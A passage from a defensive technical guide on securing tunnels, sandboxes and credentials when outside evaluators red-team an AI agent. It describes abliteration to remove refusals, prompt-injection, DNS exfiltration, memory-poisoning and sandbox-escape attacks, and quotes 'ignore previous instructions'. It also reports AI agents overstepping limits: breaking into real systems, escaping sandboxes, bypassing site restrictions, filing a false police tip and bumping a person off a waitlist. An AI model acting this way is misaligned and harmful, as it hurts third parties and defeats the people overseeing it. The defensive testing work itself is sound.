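ngrok says its cloud service then "can not see the payloads". The claim is credible, because the private key never leaves the laptop, but it depends on the evaluator checking the certificate. The owner signs the certificate in ngrok's example, so no public authority vouches for it, and a caller without a copy gets a verification error. An evaluator who turned off verification to get rid of the error would lose the protection. An intruder at the relay could then present a different certificate, read each message and pass it on. The owner should therefore send the evaluator the certificate by some route other than the tunnel, and the evaluator should accept only that one.

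When traffic is decrypted on the laptop, ngrok can no longer apply rules that depend on the content of a web request, so the adapter has to check the endpoint secret itself. The address allowlist still works if the owner moves it to the stage where ngrok accepts the connection. ngrok's standalone client and Go library can terminate TLS, but its Python library can't, and Vijil built its package in Python. With Python, the connection has to stay encrypted until it reaches the adapter, which decrypts it.

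For a short test on invented data, ngrok's ordinary HTTPS endpoint is good enough. If the agent reads contracts or unreleased code, the extra work is worthwhile because one fewer company can then read the data.

Other tunnels differ mainly in who runs the relay. LangWatch uses a Cloudflare quick tunnel by default, and Cloudflare controls the certificate for those addresses, so its servers can presumably read the messages. Confident AI and OpenAI each run the relay and also request the answers, so decrypting the answers there doesn't expose them to another company.

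### Anthropic's three layers

Anthropic lists three layers of protection for its MCP tunnels, which run over Cloudflare's network. Each layer guards against a different danger:

- The outer layer is mutual TLS between Anthropic and Cloudflare, combined with a check of IP addresses. It keeps unauthorised callers out of the tunnel but hides nothing from Cloudflare, where this encryption ends.
- The inner layer is a second TLS connection inside the first. It runs from Anthropic's servers to the customer's proxy. The tunnel client, which is Cloudflare's software, handles only encrypted data even though it runs on the customer's machine. Anthropic describes the proxy as the first place inside the network where the messages are readable.
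- The third layer is OAuth, a standard that lets a user give a program limited access through a token. Each MCP server behind the tunnel should demand one, so that a request that came through the tunnel legitimately still can't use every tool. The customer has to set this layer up.

Breaking the second layer may also defeat the third, so Anthropic overstates their separation when it calls the layers independent. OAuth tokens travel inside the inner layer, and Anthropic warns that a thief with the tunnel token and a proxy key could read them. The thief could then try those tokens on any server within reach.

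The inner layer of encryption also ends at the proxy. In Anthropic's example, the proxy forwards requests to an internal server over plain HTTP, so someone who can capture traffic on the office network could read them. This risk is small when the proxy and the agent run on the same laptop.

An evaluator could copy the first two layers almost unchanged. In place of the third, an owner could run the tests under a special user account that can open only a few chosen files. Anthropic recommends OAuth partly because it allows this kind of per-user control, and advises customers to expose only the tools and data a server needs. Restricting files is the most effective measure here, because a contract the agent can't open doesn't reach the model provider, the trace or the judge either.

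### What encryption doesn't hide

Cloudflare still receives some data from Anthropic's tunnels: the public IP address and a fingerprint of the customer's machine, the timing and volume of the traffic, and the tunnel's subdomain. The IP address may identify the company, and the subdomain links one session to the next. Traffic volume can reveal something about the results because refusals tend to be short. An observer who knew that a security test was running might estimate how many attacks got a long answer. Anthropic says that its agreement with Cloudflare restricts the use of this data, which is a legal safeguard rather than a technical one.

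The hostname is visible to even more people because a caller normally sends it unencrypted at the start of a TLS connection. ngrok doesn't yet support Encrypted Client Hello, an extension that hides it, so anyone on the network path between the evaluator and ngrok can read an address like "acme-contracts-agent". A random name keeps the address from revealing the company or what the agent does. LangWatch's library also registers the computer's own name, which on a personal laptop often includes the owner's name.

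No layer of encryption hides data from the service that receives it. The inner connection ends at Anthropic's servers, so they read everything the customer's tools return. An evaluator also reads every answer it receives. Encryption can reduce the number of other readers, but only the owner can limit what the evaluator learns, by choosing what to send.

### Sending less

The simplest way to protect a real contract is to replace it with an invented one. LangWatch advises users to remove personal data from test scenarios and says that the test "works the same with invented details". This is true of a customer's name but less true of a whole folder, because real files contain duplicates, scanned pages and contradictory versions that an agent may handle badly, and someone inventing a folder would have to think to include them. A made-up password, though, is about as good as a real one for testing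 whether the agent gives passwords away.

Redaction keeps the real files and removes sensitive parts from what is sent. *Test Replay now redacts sensitive network data before upload* (Noonan, 2026) describes how the web-testing company Cypress does this with recordings of test runs. Its software runs on the user's machine, where it replaces credentials and similar values with the word "redacted" before uploading the rest. LangWatch's fault-reporting tool searches for more patterns, including email addresses, phone numbers and card numbers. It sends text that matches no pattern "as written". Both tools would probably miss a discount of 18%, because it looks like any other number.

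Redaction can also spoil a security test. If the adapter silently deletes a key from the agent's answer, the evaluator concludes that the agent kept the key secret. That score is fair only if the same filter protects the agent in normal use. Replacing each key with a visible label mostly solves this problem, because the evaluator can count the leaks without receiving the keys. The owner has to filter traces as well as answers, and the filter doesn't affect the agent's calls to its model provider.

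A stricter option is to do the scoring on the owner's side and return only results. Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, describe a 2023 project in which outside researchers studied the recommendation algorithm of the video platform Dailymotion in this way:

1. Dailymotion put its data on a secure server and gave the researchers mock data on which to develop their code.
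2. The researchers submitted the code with an explanation of what they wanted to find out.
3. Dailymotion reviewed the proposal and let the code run on the real data.

The researchers learned, without seeing the data, that the algorithm did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos. The review in the third step is essential because scores alone can reveal a lot. Suppose an evaluator asks an agent what a contract is worth and scores the answer as a pass if the number is above 500,000. The evaluator can then repeat the question with different thresholds, halving the range of possible values each time. Twenty pass-or-fail results can distinguish about a million (2^20) possibilities, so the evaluator can determine any six-digit amount without receiving a transcript.

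For AI agents, scoring on the laptop has three more drawbacks. The evaluator has to send its scoring rules to the owner. Any judge model also has to run on the laptop, and one small enough to do so may judge less well than a large hosted model. The evaluator also can't read the answers to find faults. In the Vijil test, an irrelevant answer about GPS coordinates was the clue that Hans's adapter was dropping messages. A report containing only the score of 97.56 would have left that answer out.

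Limiting how long the evaluator keeps transcripts doesn't change the test. The evaluator reads and scores everything, then deletes the transcripts after an agreed time. But nobody can then re-score the answers if the judge turns out to have been wrong, or settle a dispute about what the agent did. A reasonable compromise is to keep the transcripts until the owner has had a few weeks to challenge the result, and only the scores after that. The agreement has to name every company that holds a copy, because deleting the evaluator's copy doesn't delete the ones held by the judge's provider or in the relay's log.

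### The evaluator's questions on the owner's machine

The evaluator also reveals data to the agent's owner. Each test question arrives on the laptop as readable text, even if it was encrypted in transit, and the owner can record it by adding one line of code to the adapter. An owner who runs the tunnel from their own ngrok account doesn't need to add any code, because ngrok's "Traffic Inspector" displays the web requests passing through a tunnel and can replay any captured request with one click. The owner could collect a full set of tests, replay it after every change to the agent and invite the evaluator back once the answers look good.

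Most owners can't retrain the model behind their agent, but they can put the answers to an evaluator's questions in the agent's instructions or in a file it searches. The agent also forwards the questions to the model provider with every call, so the provider could train on them if its contract with the owner allows that. An evaluator that tests many agents built on the same model therefore sends its questions to the same provider repeatedly.

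A secure enclave can hide audit questions from AI companies. Beers and Toner mention one reason to do this, which is that companies could train on the questions, but they don't measure how much such training raises scores. An evaluator can estimate this by holding back some questions and comparing an agent's results on used and unused questions of similar difficulty. A much higher score on the used questions suggests that they have leaked. The evaluator then has to write new ones, which makes later results harder to compare with earlier ones.

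LangWatch's tests use a simulated user that improvises within a fixed situation, so a recording of one conversation won't match the next. This only partly protects the test, because an owner with several recordings could work out the situation. Everyone with access to a LangWatch project can also read its scenarios, including the pass criteria, so an outside evaluator who wants to keep them private shouldn't give the owner access.

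The owner's and evaluator's interests conflict most directly over whether the owner may review a test before it runs. Dailymotion could protect its data by reading the researchers' code before running it, but an owner who reads test questions in advance can prepare for them. The parties can avoid much of this conflict if the owner chooses which folders the test user may open and accepts that anything in them may reach the evaluator. The evaluator can then keep its questions private until it sends them.

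## Protecting the owner's files, keys and accounts while the agent is under attack

A test user that can open only a few chosen folders limits what the agent can read. But many agents can also send email, pay invoices and delete files, and no check at the tunnel or the adapter covers those actions. For example, an evaluator might test whether an office agent obeys hidden instructions by sending it a supplier's letter with a line at the bottom telling it to forward all invoices to an outside address. The message passes the checks because it is a legitimate part of the test, sent from a permitted address with the right endpoint secret. If the agent obeys and the mailbox is real, the evaluator finds a weakness, but the test also sends the owner's invoices to a stranger.

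### How small risks add up over a test

Suppose each hostile prompt has a 0.5% chance of causing a harmful action, independently of the others. Over 500 prompts, the chance of at least one harmful action is 1 − 0.995^500, or about 92%. It passes 50% at the 139th prompt. To keep the risk over all 500 prompts to 1%, the owner would need an agent that fails on only about one hostile prompt in 50,000.

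Evaluators send many variations of the same attack, and an agent that falls for one will probably fall for others, so real prompts aren't independent. The chance of finishing the whole test without a harmful action is therefore higher than 8%. But the expected number of harmful actions is still 2.5 (500 × 0.005), so a session with one harmful action will probably have several.

The 0.5% is only an illustration, and the true figure can be far higher. Constantin (2026), in *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page*, reports that a researcher got Anthropic's coding agent to run an attacker's code up to 80% of the time by asking it to summarise a web page. At that rate, two attempts give an attacker a 96% chance of success. An owner should therefore assume the agent will do something harmful during the test, and make sure it can only harm things that don't matter.

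### Layers around the agent

The first step is to run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what it can reach. The simplest sandbox is a separate user account, which the operating system stops from opening the owner's private files if the owner has set the permissions correctly. A container is stricter because a program inside it can reach only the folders that the owner has connected to it. But it shares the laptop's kernel, the core of the operating system, and a flaw in the kernel can let a program escape. A virtual machine has its own kernel and is harder to escape, but it needs more memory.

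A container is probably enough for an ordinary office agent, but a virtual machine is worth the trouble for an agent built on one of the strongest models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models used an unknown vulnerability to escape a sealed sandbox during an evaluation. Neither a container nor a virtual machine helps much if the owner gives it access to the whole home folder for convenience.

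Inside the sandbox, the agent should work on copies of the owner's files. If it deletes a copied folder, the owner can restore it in seconds. Passwords and keys need fake replacements, because a leaked copy would work as well as the original. If a fake password that exists nowhere else appears in an answer or an outgoing request, the agent has leaked it.

Copies can't undo a sent email or a payment, so the owner can replace the real tool with a stand-in that has the same name, accepts the same inputs and returns the same kind of reply. An email stand-in writes the message to a file and replies "sent". A payment stand-in records the amount and returns an invented receipt, and a deletion stand-in moves the file to a holding folder. The stand-ins have to keep track of what the agent has done. If the agent deletes a file but still sees it when it next lists the folder, it may try again or conclude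 that the tool is broken.

An agent that can run its own commands can bypass the email tool by writing a few lines of code that contact a mail server directly. The sandbox therefore needs network limits too. A strict rule allows connections to the agent's model provider and the stand-ins, and blocks all others, including those to the home network and other programs on the laptop. The rule also has to cover DNS, the system that translates hostnames into addresses, because a program can hide data in the names it looks up.

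Spending and time limits stop an agent that gets stuck in a loop, whether by accident or because a prompt caused it. The owner can create a separate key with the model provider for the test and cap its spending. If a normal answer costs 20 cents, 500 tests cost about $100, so a cap of $150 leaves some room for long answers.

Finally, a human must be able to stop the run. The stop switch has to end the agent's processes, since closing the tunnel may leave them running. Nobody can follow 500 tests as they happen, so the human also needs an automatic monitor. Anthropic built a classifier for its own evaluations that detects attempts to break out of the test environment. It blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person. An owner with one laptop can get part of this protection from two simple rules that stop the run if the fake password appears in an outgoing request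 or if the agent tries to reach a forbidden address.

### Keeping real keys out of the agent

Some services have no good stand-in. The agent needs its model provider, for instance, and the provider wants a real key. Credential brokering lets an agent use a key without holding it. Infisical, a company that sells software for managing keys and passwords, documents a version that runs entirely on the owner's computer:

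1. The owner logs in and lists the services the agent may use, with the host and the credential for each.
2. The owner starts the agent through Infisical's command. The command fetches the real credentials into its own memory and doesn't write them to disk.
3. The command checks that the sandbox works, starts a proxy outside it and launches the agent inside. It removes environment variables (settings that a program inherits when it starts) whose names contain words such as TOKEN or PASSWORD. For some services it puts a placeholder where the key would be.
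4. The agent sends a request through the proxy, which can decrypt it because the agent has been set up to trust a certificate made on the same machine. If the host is on the owner's list, the proxy inserts the real key and sends the request on.
5. When the agent exits, the proxy forgets the keys and revokes any temporary ones it had created.

If a hostile prompt gets the agent to print all its settings, the evaluator receives a placeholder instead of the real key, and the placeholder doesn't work anywhere else. The sandbox also blocks the places where keys are usually stored, such as the SSH key folder and the system's password store. The agent can connect to anything outside the sandbox only through the proxy. Direct connections and DNS lookups fail. Connections to other programs on the same laptop also fail, which protects the many programs that trust any connection from the loopback address.

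That last restriction complicates a test on Linux, where a sandboxed program has its own private network. If the adapter runs inside the sandbox with the agent, the tunnel client can't reach it. The owner can instead run the adapter outside the sandbox and have it start the sandboxed agent for each message.

The defaults suit ordinary development work but are too loose for a session with hostile prompts. Requests to hosts that aren't on the list go through without a key unless the owner sets an option to block them, and most files that don't hold credentials stay readable. A manipulated agent can therefore read a contract and upload it to any website. The owner might not notice, because the optional log leaves out requests to unlisted hosts unless the owner asks for more detail. An owner should block unlisted hosts and turn on the detailed log before the first test.

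On some Linux systems the private network isn't available. Infisical's command then prints a warning and lets the agent share the laptop's network, where any program that ignores the proxy settings can connect directly. On Windows, the agent runs without a sandbox. Environment variables are removed by name, so a database password inside a variable called DATABASE_URL would remain.

Even when everything is set up correctly, the proxy checks only where a request is going. An agent with a key for GitHub, a site that stores code, could delete a repository or publish private code in a public one, and the proxy would add the key to either request. An agent can do this kind of harm without an attacker. *AI agent hacks gym booking system* (Sharma, 2026) describes an Australian who asked his agent to book a gym class. The agent was supposed to use the booking service, but it found a flaw in the software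 that let it reserve classes months early, and it removed another person from a waitlist without being asked.

A read-only key, or one for a test account with nothing valuable in it, limits the damage whatever the agent decides to do. In a test, a stranger writes the prompts, so a separate account with a few test keys is a real boundary. Infisical runs its proxy with the owner's full permissions and argues that "a permission boundary between you and yourself would be theater", which is reasonable when the owner writes the prompts.

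### Red Hat's test of three levels of protection

Infisical's documentation describes a design but reports no attacks on it. *Testing infrastructure red teaming with abliterated models* (2026), published by the software company Red Hat, describes a test of similar measures. Red Hat's Roy Belio attacked OpenClaw, the agent from the gym story, in three set-ups, using 91 hostile prompts in each. The prompts came from 15 probes, small attack programs he wrote for the open-source scanner garak.

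Belio wanted to test the protection around the agent, so a model that refused the attacks was no use to him. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused every one. He chose a version of the open model Qwen3.5 from which someone had removed the ability to refuse, a procedure called abliteration. It works in three stages:

- Run the model on harmful and harmless prompts and record its internal activations, which are long lists of numbers.
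- Subtract the average for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones. The difference, scaled to length one, is a vector r that points in the "refusal direction".
- Replace each relevant weight matrix W with W − r(rᵀW), so that the matrix can no longer write anything in that direction.

The resulting model went along with every prompt. When a command failed, it read the error message and tried another way.

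In the first set-up, the agent ran its tools on the same server component that held its keys, including 22 sensitive environment variables. The second moved the tools to a separate container without keys and restricted that container's network access. The third added a classifier that screens incoming prompts for injections. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Attack | No protection | Sandbox and network rule | With classifier added |
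|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing keys | 50–67% | 0% | 0% |
| Taking over the server cluster | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Injections in encoded text | 56% | 11% | 0% |
| Escaping the sandbox | 50% | 38% | 0% |
| Misusing tools | 17–40% | 20–38% | 17–50% |
| Poisoning the agent's memory | 25–67% | 17–25% | 33–50% |

Moving the tools away from the keys made the largest difference because the container where the commands ran had no keys to steal. Credential brokering relies on the same separation.

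The network rule was less secure than the table suggests because it allowed DNS lookups to any server. Belio used these lookups to send the contents of a system file to a public DNS server. He fixed this by allowing lookups only at the cluster's own DNS servers. He had first tried a rule with the DNS service's address, but it had no effect because the cluster translates that address before applying the rule. On a laptop, too, the owner should try a lookup from inside the sandbox instead of trusting the settings.

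The classifier caught prompts that try to override the agent's instructions, such as those that begin "ignore previous instructions". It let through a request to read a password file and post it to an outside server, because the request was worded as an ordinary task. Adding a classifier only for the test has another drawback, because it blocks prompts the evaluator wants to try.

None of the measures reliably stopped attacks on the agent's memory, in which a prompt tells the agent to write something into the notes it will read in later sessions. These attacks are hard to block because the agent is supposed to write to its notes and the attack needs no network. Red Hat's article calls this an open problem, which is true for an agent in daily use. A test session is easier to protect, because the owner can restore the notes from a clean copy after each prompt and delete the working copy at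 the end. If the owner restores the notes only at the end, one successful attack can affect every later test in the session.

The percentages are coarse because each of the 15 probes had only about six of the 91 prompts, so one success changes a probe's result by about 17 points. One memory attack's success rate rose from 17% to 33% when Belio added the classifier, which probably means two successes in six instead of one. The zeros are also uncertain, since an attack that works a third of the time would fail six times in a row about 9% of the time. The zero for stolen keys is more reliable than the others because it has a clear mechanical cause.

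The 38% for sandbox escapes is puzzling, because Belio tried eight ways of gaining more rights inside the sandbox and all of them failed. The article doesn't explain the difference, but the scanner may have counted some failed attempts as successes. Belio also warns that the eight methods failed partly by luck, because the result depended on how SSH happens to separate its processes.

The test ran on a server cluster with one agent and one fairly small model. That model never refuses, which makes it the worst case for obedience, but a stronger model might find ways out of the sandbox that this one missed. The sandbox is still needed with Claude and Gemini, even though they refused the attack. They received it openly as a request, whereas the web page that hijacked Claude Code reached the agent as material to summarise.

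### Stand-in tools that deliver the attack

In August 2026 Red Hat introduced MiDojo, an open-source tool for testing agents against attacks that arrive in their data. It puts a layer of fake tools between the agent and the real ones. When the agent asks for the weather or a customer's record, the fake tool can fetch the real answer, add a hostile instruction to it, record what the agent does next, or combine these. An agent that uses MCP needs no changes, because the fake tools appear to it as an ordinary MCP server.

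Fake tools can forward requests that only read data and intercept those that send, pay or delete. This suits an owner who wants realistic tests without the risk. But the owner has to configure the tools carefully, because a forwarded deletion would delete the real file.

MiDojo gives two scores, one for resisting the attack and one for finishing the task, so an agent can't score well on both by refusing to do anything. It also checks whether the attack reached the agent and marks the test as not applicable if it didn't. Such a check would have exposed the fault in Joel Hans's adapter. Hans could also have used a fake tool to test his agent with hostile commit messages. Red Hat's announcement explains how MiDojo works but gives no results from using it.

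### Anthropic's agents on real websites

AI models can break into outside systems during a test if the test environment is less closed than the testers believe. In July, Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that three of Anthropic's models had broken into systems belonging to three organisations during security exercises run with an outside testing firm, Irregular. A misunderstanding between the two companies had left the test environment connected to the internet.

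Anthropic checked about 141,000 records of test runs to find these cases but missed a fourth break-in, from January 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company discovered it only in August. Reviewing logs months later cannot prevent a break-in, which is a good argument for a monitor that can stop a run while it is happening.

In all four cases, the testers had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access. Anthropic thinks this made matters worse because models that saw signs of the real internet may have explained them away. It now asks outside evaluators who run security tests on its unreleased models to write limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of statements that may be false. It also asks them to keep API keys outside the sandbox, block every connection except the one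 to the model, and check this before every evaluation.

This kind of harm can happen without an accident. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a security exercise, as it routinely did at the time. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

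Most owners will never run such a test. The models in it were working without their usual safeguards against hacking, on tasks that reward persistence. A later report is closer to ordinary use. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes four kinds of behaviour by Claude on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies:

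- It exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form that it should have left alone.
- It worked around a restriction to get data that required a token or a fee.
- It used link-shortening services to get past limits in its tool for fetching web pages.

Anthropic says the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and considers them much less serious than the earlier break-ins. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that in one case Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, wrote on a police department's form that it might have information about a homicide and recalled "seeing someone matching the description in the area". It left the name and contact fields empty.

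Two of these cases show where network limits fall short. A list of permitted hosts wouldn't have stopped the police tip if the police site was on the list, because anyone who can read a page can usually submit its form. An owner could have the proxy block the type of request that normally submits forms, but some sites also accept changes through ordinary page requests. The link shorteners are a reason to enforce limits outside the agent's tools. A filter that looks only at the address the agent enters can't check where a short link leads, but a proxy that handles all traffic can check the new request when the link redirects.

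*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations. *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026) adds that the suspension covers all of these evaluations and will last until the company is confident that it can monitor and control its agents. The company also said that its alignment training is not yet sufficient for skills such as searching and using a computer. If the model's developer won't rely on training to keep an agent within bounds, the owner of a laptop shouldn't either. Blocking live internet access is a sensible default for tests with hostile prompts, with exceptions for sites the agent can't do without.

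### What containment does to the result

The safest set-up is also the least realistic. An agent that researches companies on the web is hardly the same agent without web access, and saved copies of a few hundred pages only partly replace the live web. Red Hat likewise complains that developers using AgentDojo, an earlier framework, end up testing a copy because they rebuild the agent's surroundings as a simulation.

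Stand-ins can make the agent look safer or more dangerous than it is. A mailbox with four messages and a bank that approves every payment may make the agent conclude that it is in a test. It might then behave more carefully than it would at work, which would make its score too good. Or it might decide that nothing is at stake and do things it would never do to a real customer. Anthropic attributed its break-ins to the models' persistent belief that their surroundings were simulated, which suggests that the second can happen.

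Anthropic has found that when a target is offline or a task is impossible, agents often look for another way to complete the task. A stand-in payment tool that always returns an error, or a network rule that blocks a site the task requires, could therefore provoke behaviour that the evaluator then marks down. Before the hostile prompts begin, the owner should confirm that the agent can finish some ordinary tasks inside the sandbox.

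Those ordinary tasks can also help measure the distortion. The owner gives the agent the same 20 harmless jobs twice, once with the real tools and once with the stand-ins, and compares which tools it calls and in what order. Large differences mean that the security score probably won't hold for the real set-up. Small differences are encouraging, but an agent that behaves the same way on harmless jobs with both sets of tools may still handle a suspicious request differently when real money is involved.

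Tools that only read harmless data can stay real. For email, a real mail server with test accounts at both ends is more convincing than a simulated one, and it is safe if the server refuses every other recipient. Payments and deletions are worth faking even if that makes the test less realistic, because a single mistake can do serious damage and, by the calculation above, a mistake is likely.

The evaluator should also record whether the agent refused an attack or attempted the harmful action and the sandbox blocked it. The owner's files stay intact during the test in both cases, but if the owner's everyday set-up has no such sandbox, only a refusal would have protected them there.

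## Closing the session and checking that it is closed

After the last test, the tunnel is still open and both credentials still work. Stopping the tunnel client shuts down only part of what the session created.

| Created for the session | After the tunnel client stops | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|
| Connection to the relay | Closes | Owner or relay |
| Public address | No longer leads to the laptop, but may return at the next start | Holder of the relay account |
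| Tunnel token | Still valid | Holder of the relay account |
| Endpoint secret | Still valid if the adapter runs again | Owner, by changing it |
| Evaluator's saved settings | Often unchanged | Evaluator, or the owner through an account there |
| Processes the agent started | Still running | Owner |
| Temporary files and local logs | Still on the disk | Owner |
| Logs at the relay and the evaluator | Unchanged | Those companies |

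The client can clear only the data it holds. When ngrok's client stops, for example, it clears the recent requests it keeps in memory for replay, up to 50 MB. The tunnel token stays in the configuration file and remains valid because ngrok controls which tokens its servers accept. In the Vijil test, the token belonged to Vijil's ngrok account, so the agent's owner couldn't revoke it. ngrok's article says the arrangement winds down after the evaluation but doesn't mention revoking the token.

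The evaluator can't see what remains on the laptop. In one of Zhang and Jiang's tests, a session left a terminal open on the child machine, but the parent listed no open terminals. Files from the session also existed only on the child.

### A normal exit and a crash

While LangWatch's tunnel command runs, the agent's entry on the company's platform contains the tunnel's address instead of its usual one, such as a test server's. If the developer presses Ctrl-C, the command restores the usual address.

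A crash or a forced kill leaves no time to correct the entry, so every test fails until someone does. LangWatch at least makes the fault easy to recognise. It reports in the error message that the tunnel session has probably ended, and it keeps a "local tunnel" badge beside the agent's name where colleagues can see it.

The tunnel may still be open, though, because killing a program doesn't necessarily kill the programs it started. Cloudflare's client could survive the command that launched it, and the public address would then still lead to the port where LangWatch's proxy used to listen. Any program that later took that port would be open to the internet without the proxy's check. After a crash, the owner should look for a leftover "cloudflared" process before starting anything else.

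### Who could receive later requests

Colleagues or a scheduled job may keep sending tests to the old address after the session closes. If the relay has given that address to another customer, that customer receives the test questions and can return invented answers. With LangWatch, the requests would also carry the agent's ordinary login headers. The session secret would no longer work, but a login for the owner's test server might.

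A tunnel's address, even a random one, can stay on record and be easy to find after the tunnel has gone. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *Port Forwarding Services Are Forwarding Security Risks*, searched passive DNS databases, which record past hostname lookups, for addresses belonging to ngrok and Oray, a Chinese tunnel service. Between June and December 2022 they found 6,865,169 names but could reach only 275,513 (4%) of them.

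An attacker also has to be able to claim the address. *Cloudy with a Chance of Cyberattacks* (2024) studied a similar problem on cloud platforms, where attackers re-registered resources that previous customers had released but old DNS records still pointed to. It found no cases where attackers had taken over an IP address, probably because customers can choose the names of many cloud resources but usually have to take whatever IP address the provider assigns. If so, a released tunnel name that anyone can request is a better target than a randomly assigned one.

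Relays differ in what they promise about reuse:

- Anthropic gives the clearest guarantee. According to Anthropic's *Archive Tunnel*, archiving a tunnel retires its hostname, and the company never gives that name to another tunnel.
- ngrok's *Domains* explains that every account has a "dev domain", a fixed name that no other account can use. An endpoint goes there unless the owner chooses another address. A stranger can't take the name, but if the owner shares an unfinished website next week, the evaluator's forgotten test could reach it. ngrok doesn't specify what happens to a chosen name after its owner deletes it.
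- Cloudflare doesn't rule out giving an old quick tunnel's name to a new one later.
- ngrok's TCP tunnels, which carry any kind of traffic, get a random host and port each time, according to ngrok's *Domains + TCP Addresses*. A host has at most 65,535 ports, so some addresses will eventually go to new customers.

An owner should remove the address from the evaluator's settings before releasing it. If the address was under the owner's own domain, the owner also has to delete the DNS record that points to the relay.

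### Expiry that doesn't depend on clean-up

Because clean-up code can't run on a laptop whose battery has died, the relay must be able to end a session by itself. One method is a heartbeat, a short signal that the client has to answer at regular intervals. Suppose the relay sends one every 30 seconds and closes the connection after three misses, which is roughly how Zhang and Jiang's system works. The connection would then close about 60 to 90 seconds after the laptop dies, depending on how soon the next signal was due.

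A token valid for 24 hours far outlasts that 90-second limit. Suppose the relay issues one at 5 p.m. for a one-hour test, and the owner closes the laptop at 5:40 without stopping anything. The relay closes the connection by about 5:42. When the owner opens the laptop at 9 the next morning, the client reconnects automatically because the token is valid for another eight hours. The evaluator can then reach the agent again, although nobody decided to reopen the session.

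In Zhang and Jiang's design, the parent can remove a child from its register. It then sends the child an instruction to stop reconnecting and rejects any further attempts. ngrok's heartbeat keeps the tunnel open instead of limiting its life. By default, the ngrok client contacts the server every ten seconds and reconnects if it gets no reply within 15 seconds.

A heartbeat can't detect a forgotten tunnel, because the client goes on answering. That requires a lease, which is permission with an end time that the relay enforces. *RFC 0003*, a draft design for temporary tunnels, works like this:

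1. The user requests a tunnel and gives a timeout in seconds, up to 86,400 (one day).
2. The relay returns an address, a secret and the exact time at which access will end.
3. At that time the relay removes the route, whether or not the user's machine is still running.

The design also lets the user list active tunnels and revoke one early, but it doesn't specify whether removing the route closes a WebSocket that is already open. If the relay blocked only new requests, a long conversation could continue past the deadline.

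A lease also has to run from the time access is granted, rather than from the last activity. According to Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions (FAQ)* on dev tunnels, its tunnel service for developers, Microsoft deletes a tunnel by default after 30 days without activity, and the user can shorten this to as little as an hour. Any activity restarts the clock, so an evaluator's forgotten daily test could keep a tunnel from expiring indefinitely under the default setting. Anonymous access, which needs no login, is timed from when the user grants it, so a two-hour grant ends after two hours however busy the tunnel is.

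Anonymous access is a poor choice for an agent, since anyone with the address can use it. Microsoft's *Security* describes a better option for an automated evaluator, a "client access token" that lets its holder connect to the tunnel but not change it. The token currently expires after 24 hours, and only a logged-in user with management rights can renew it, so a thief can't extend a stolen copy. But it allows access to every port on the tunnel, so the owner should put only the adapter on that tunnel.

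For a one-hour test, a reasonable combination is a 90-second heartbeat timeout, a fixed 90-minute lease and a tunnel token that expires with the lease. The extra half hour allows for slow answers.

### Closing the connection and cancelling the token

A relay may check the tunnel token only when a client connects, so cancelling the token doesn't necessarily close a connection that is already open. According to Anthropic's *Rotate Tunnel Token*, replacing a token blocks new connections that use the old token but leaves existing connections open. This lets a customer change tokens without interrupting work, but someone who has already connected with a stolen token also stays connected.

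Cloudflare's *Tunnel tokens* tells customers to replace a stolen token first and then disconnect every client. If the customer disconnected the clients first, the thief's client could reconnect with the old token before the customer replaced it.

Stopping the client is not enough either, because anyone who has copied the token can start another one. The account holder also has to revoke the token. If the laptop is out of reach, the account holder can still stop the client remotely. ngrok's *Stop* documents the command for this, and ngrok's standalone client accepts such commands by default.

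Neither step affects the endpoint secret. If the owner starts the adapter next month with the same secret, every old copy works again.

### Anthropic's steps for removal and for a breach

Although Anthropic built its tunnels to reach tools, its removal procedure suits a test session too. For ordinary removal, Anthropic gives company customers five steps:

1. Record the tunnel's ID.
2. Stop the tunnel software.
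3. Remove the connectors, which are the saved settings through which Claude calls the tunnel.
4. Archive the tunnel with a fresh setup key, then revoke that key.
5. Delete the stored credentials.

The ID comes first because the archiving command needs it. Stopping the software before archiving ensures that no client keeps trying to reconnect. Archiving cancels the token and the tunnel's certificates, so the credentials are already useless when the owner deletes the files in the last step, and a copy that survives in a backup does little harm. If the owner deleted the files first and then forgot to archive, the token would still work for anyone with a copy.

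For a suspected breach, Anthropic keeps the same basic order but adds steps:

1. Stop the tunnel software at once, without waiting for requests to finish.
2. Detach the tools behind the tunnel from every session that uses them.
3. Archive the tunnel.
4. Report the breach to Anthropic.
5. Set up a new tunnel and replace any login tokens that the tools have issued.
6. Read the logs from the period in question before putting the new tunnel into service.

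The first step cuts off an intruder using the owner's tunnel software, but not one running a second client elsewhere with a stolen token. Cloudflare, whose network carries these tunnels, lets several clients serve the same tunnel. Once the owner's client stops, the intruder's client may receive all the remaining requests, and an intruder who also has the stolen private key could read them. The second and third steps cut off this access, so the owner should take them immediately or have a colleague start them alongside the first. The owner should replace the login tokens only after the old tunnel is closed, because new tokens sent through it could also leak.

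Stopping the software in the first step can delete the logs that the owner needs to read in step 6. On a single machine, Anthropic's command for stopping the software is "docker compose down", which also deletes the containers and, by default, their logs. The command "docker compose kill" stops the containers just as quickly without deleting them. For the same reason, an owner who suspects a breach should save the agent's working files and the adapter's log before cleaning up.

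If only the evaluator can cancel the token, as in Vijil's arrangement, the two sides should agree before the session on whom the owner can call to have it cancelled, including at night if the tests run then.

### A closing check

The check is easier if the owner has saved a list of running processes before the session to compare with afterwards.

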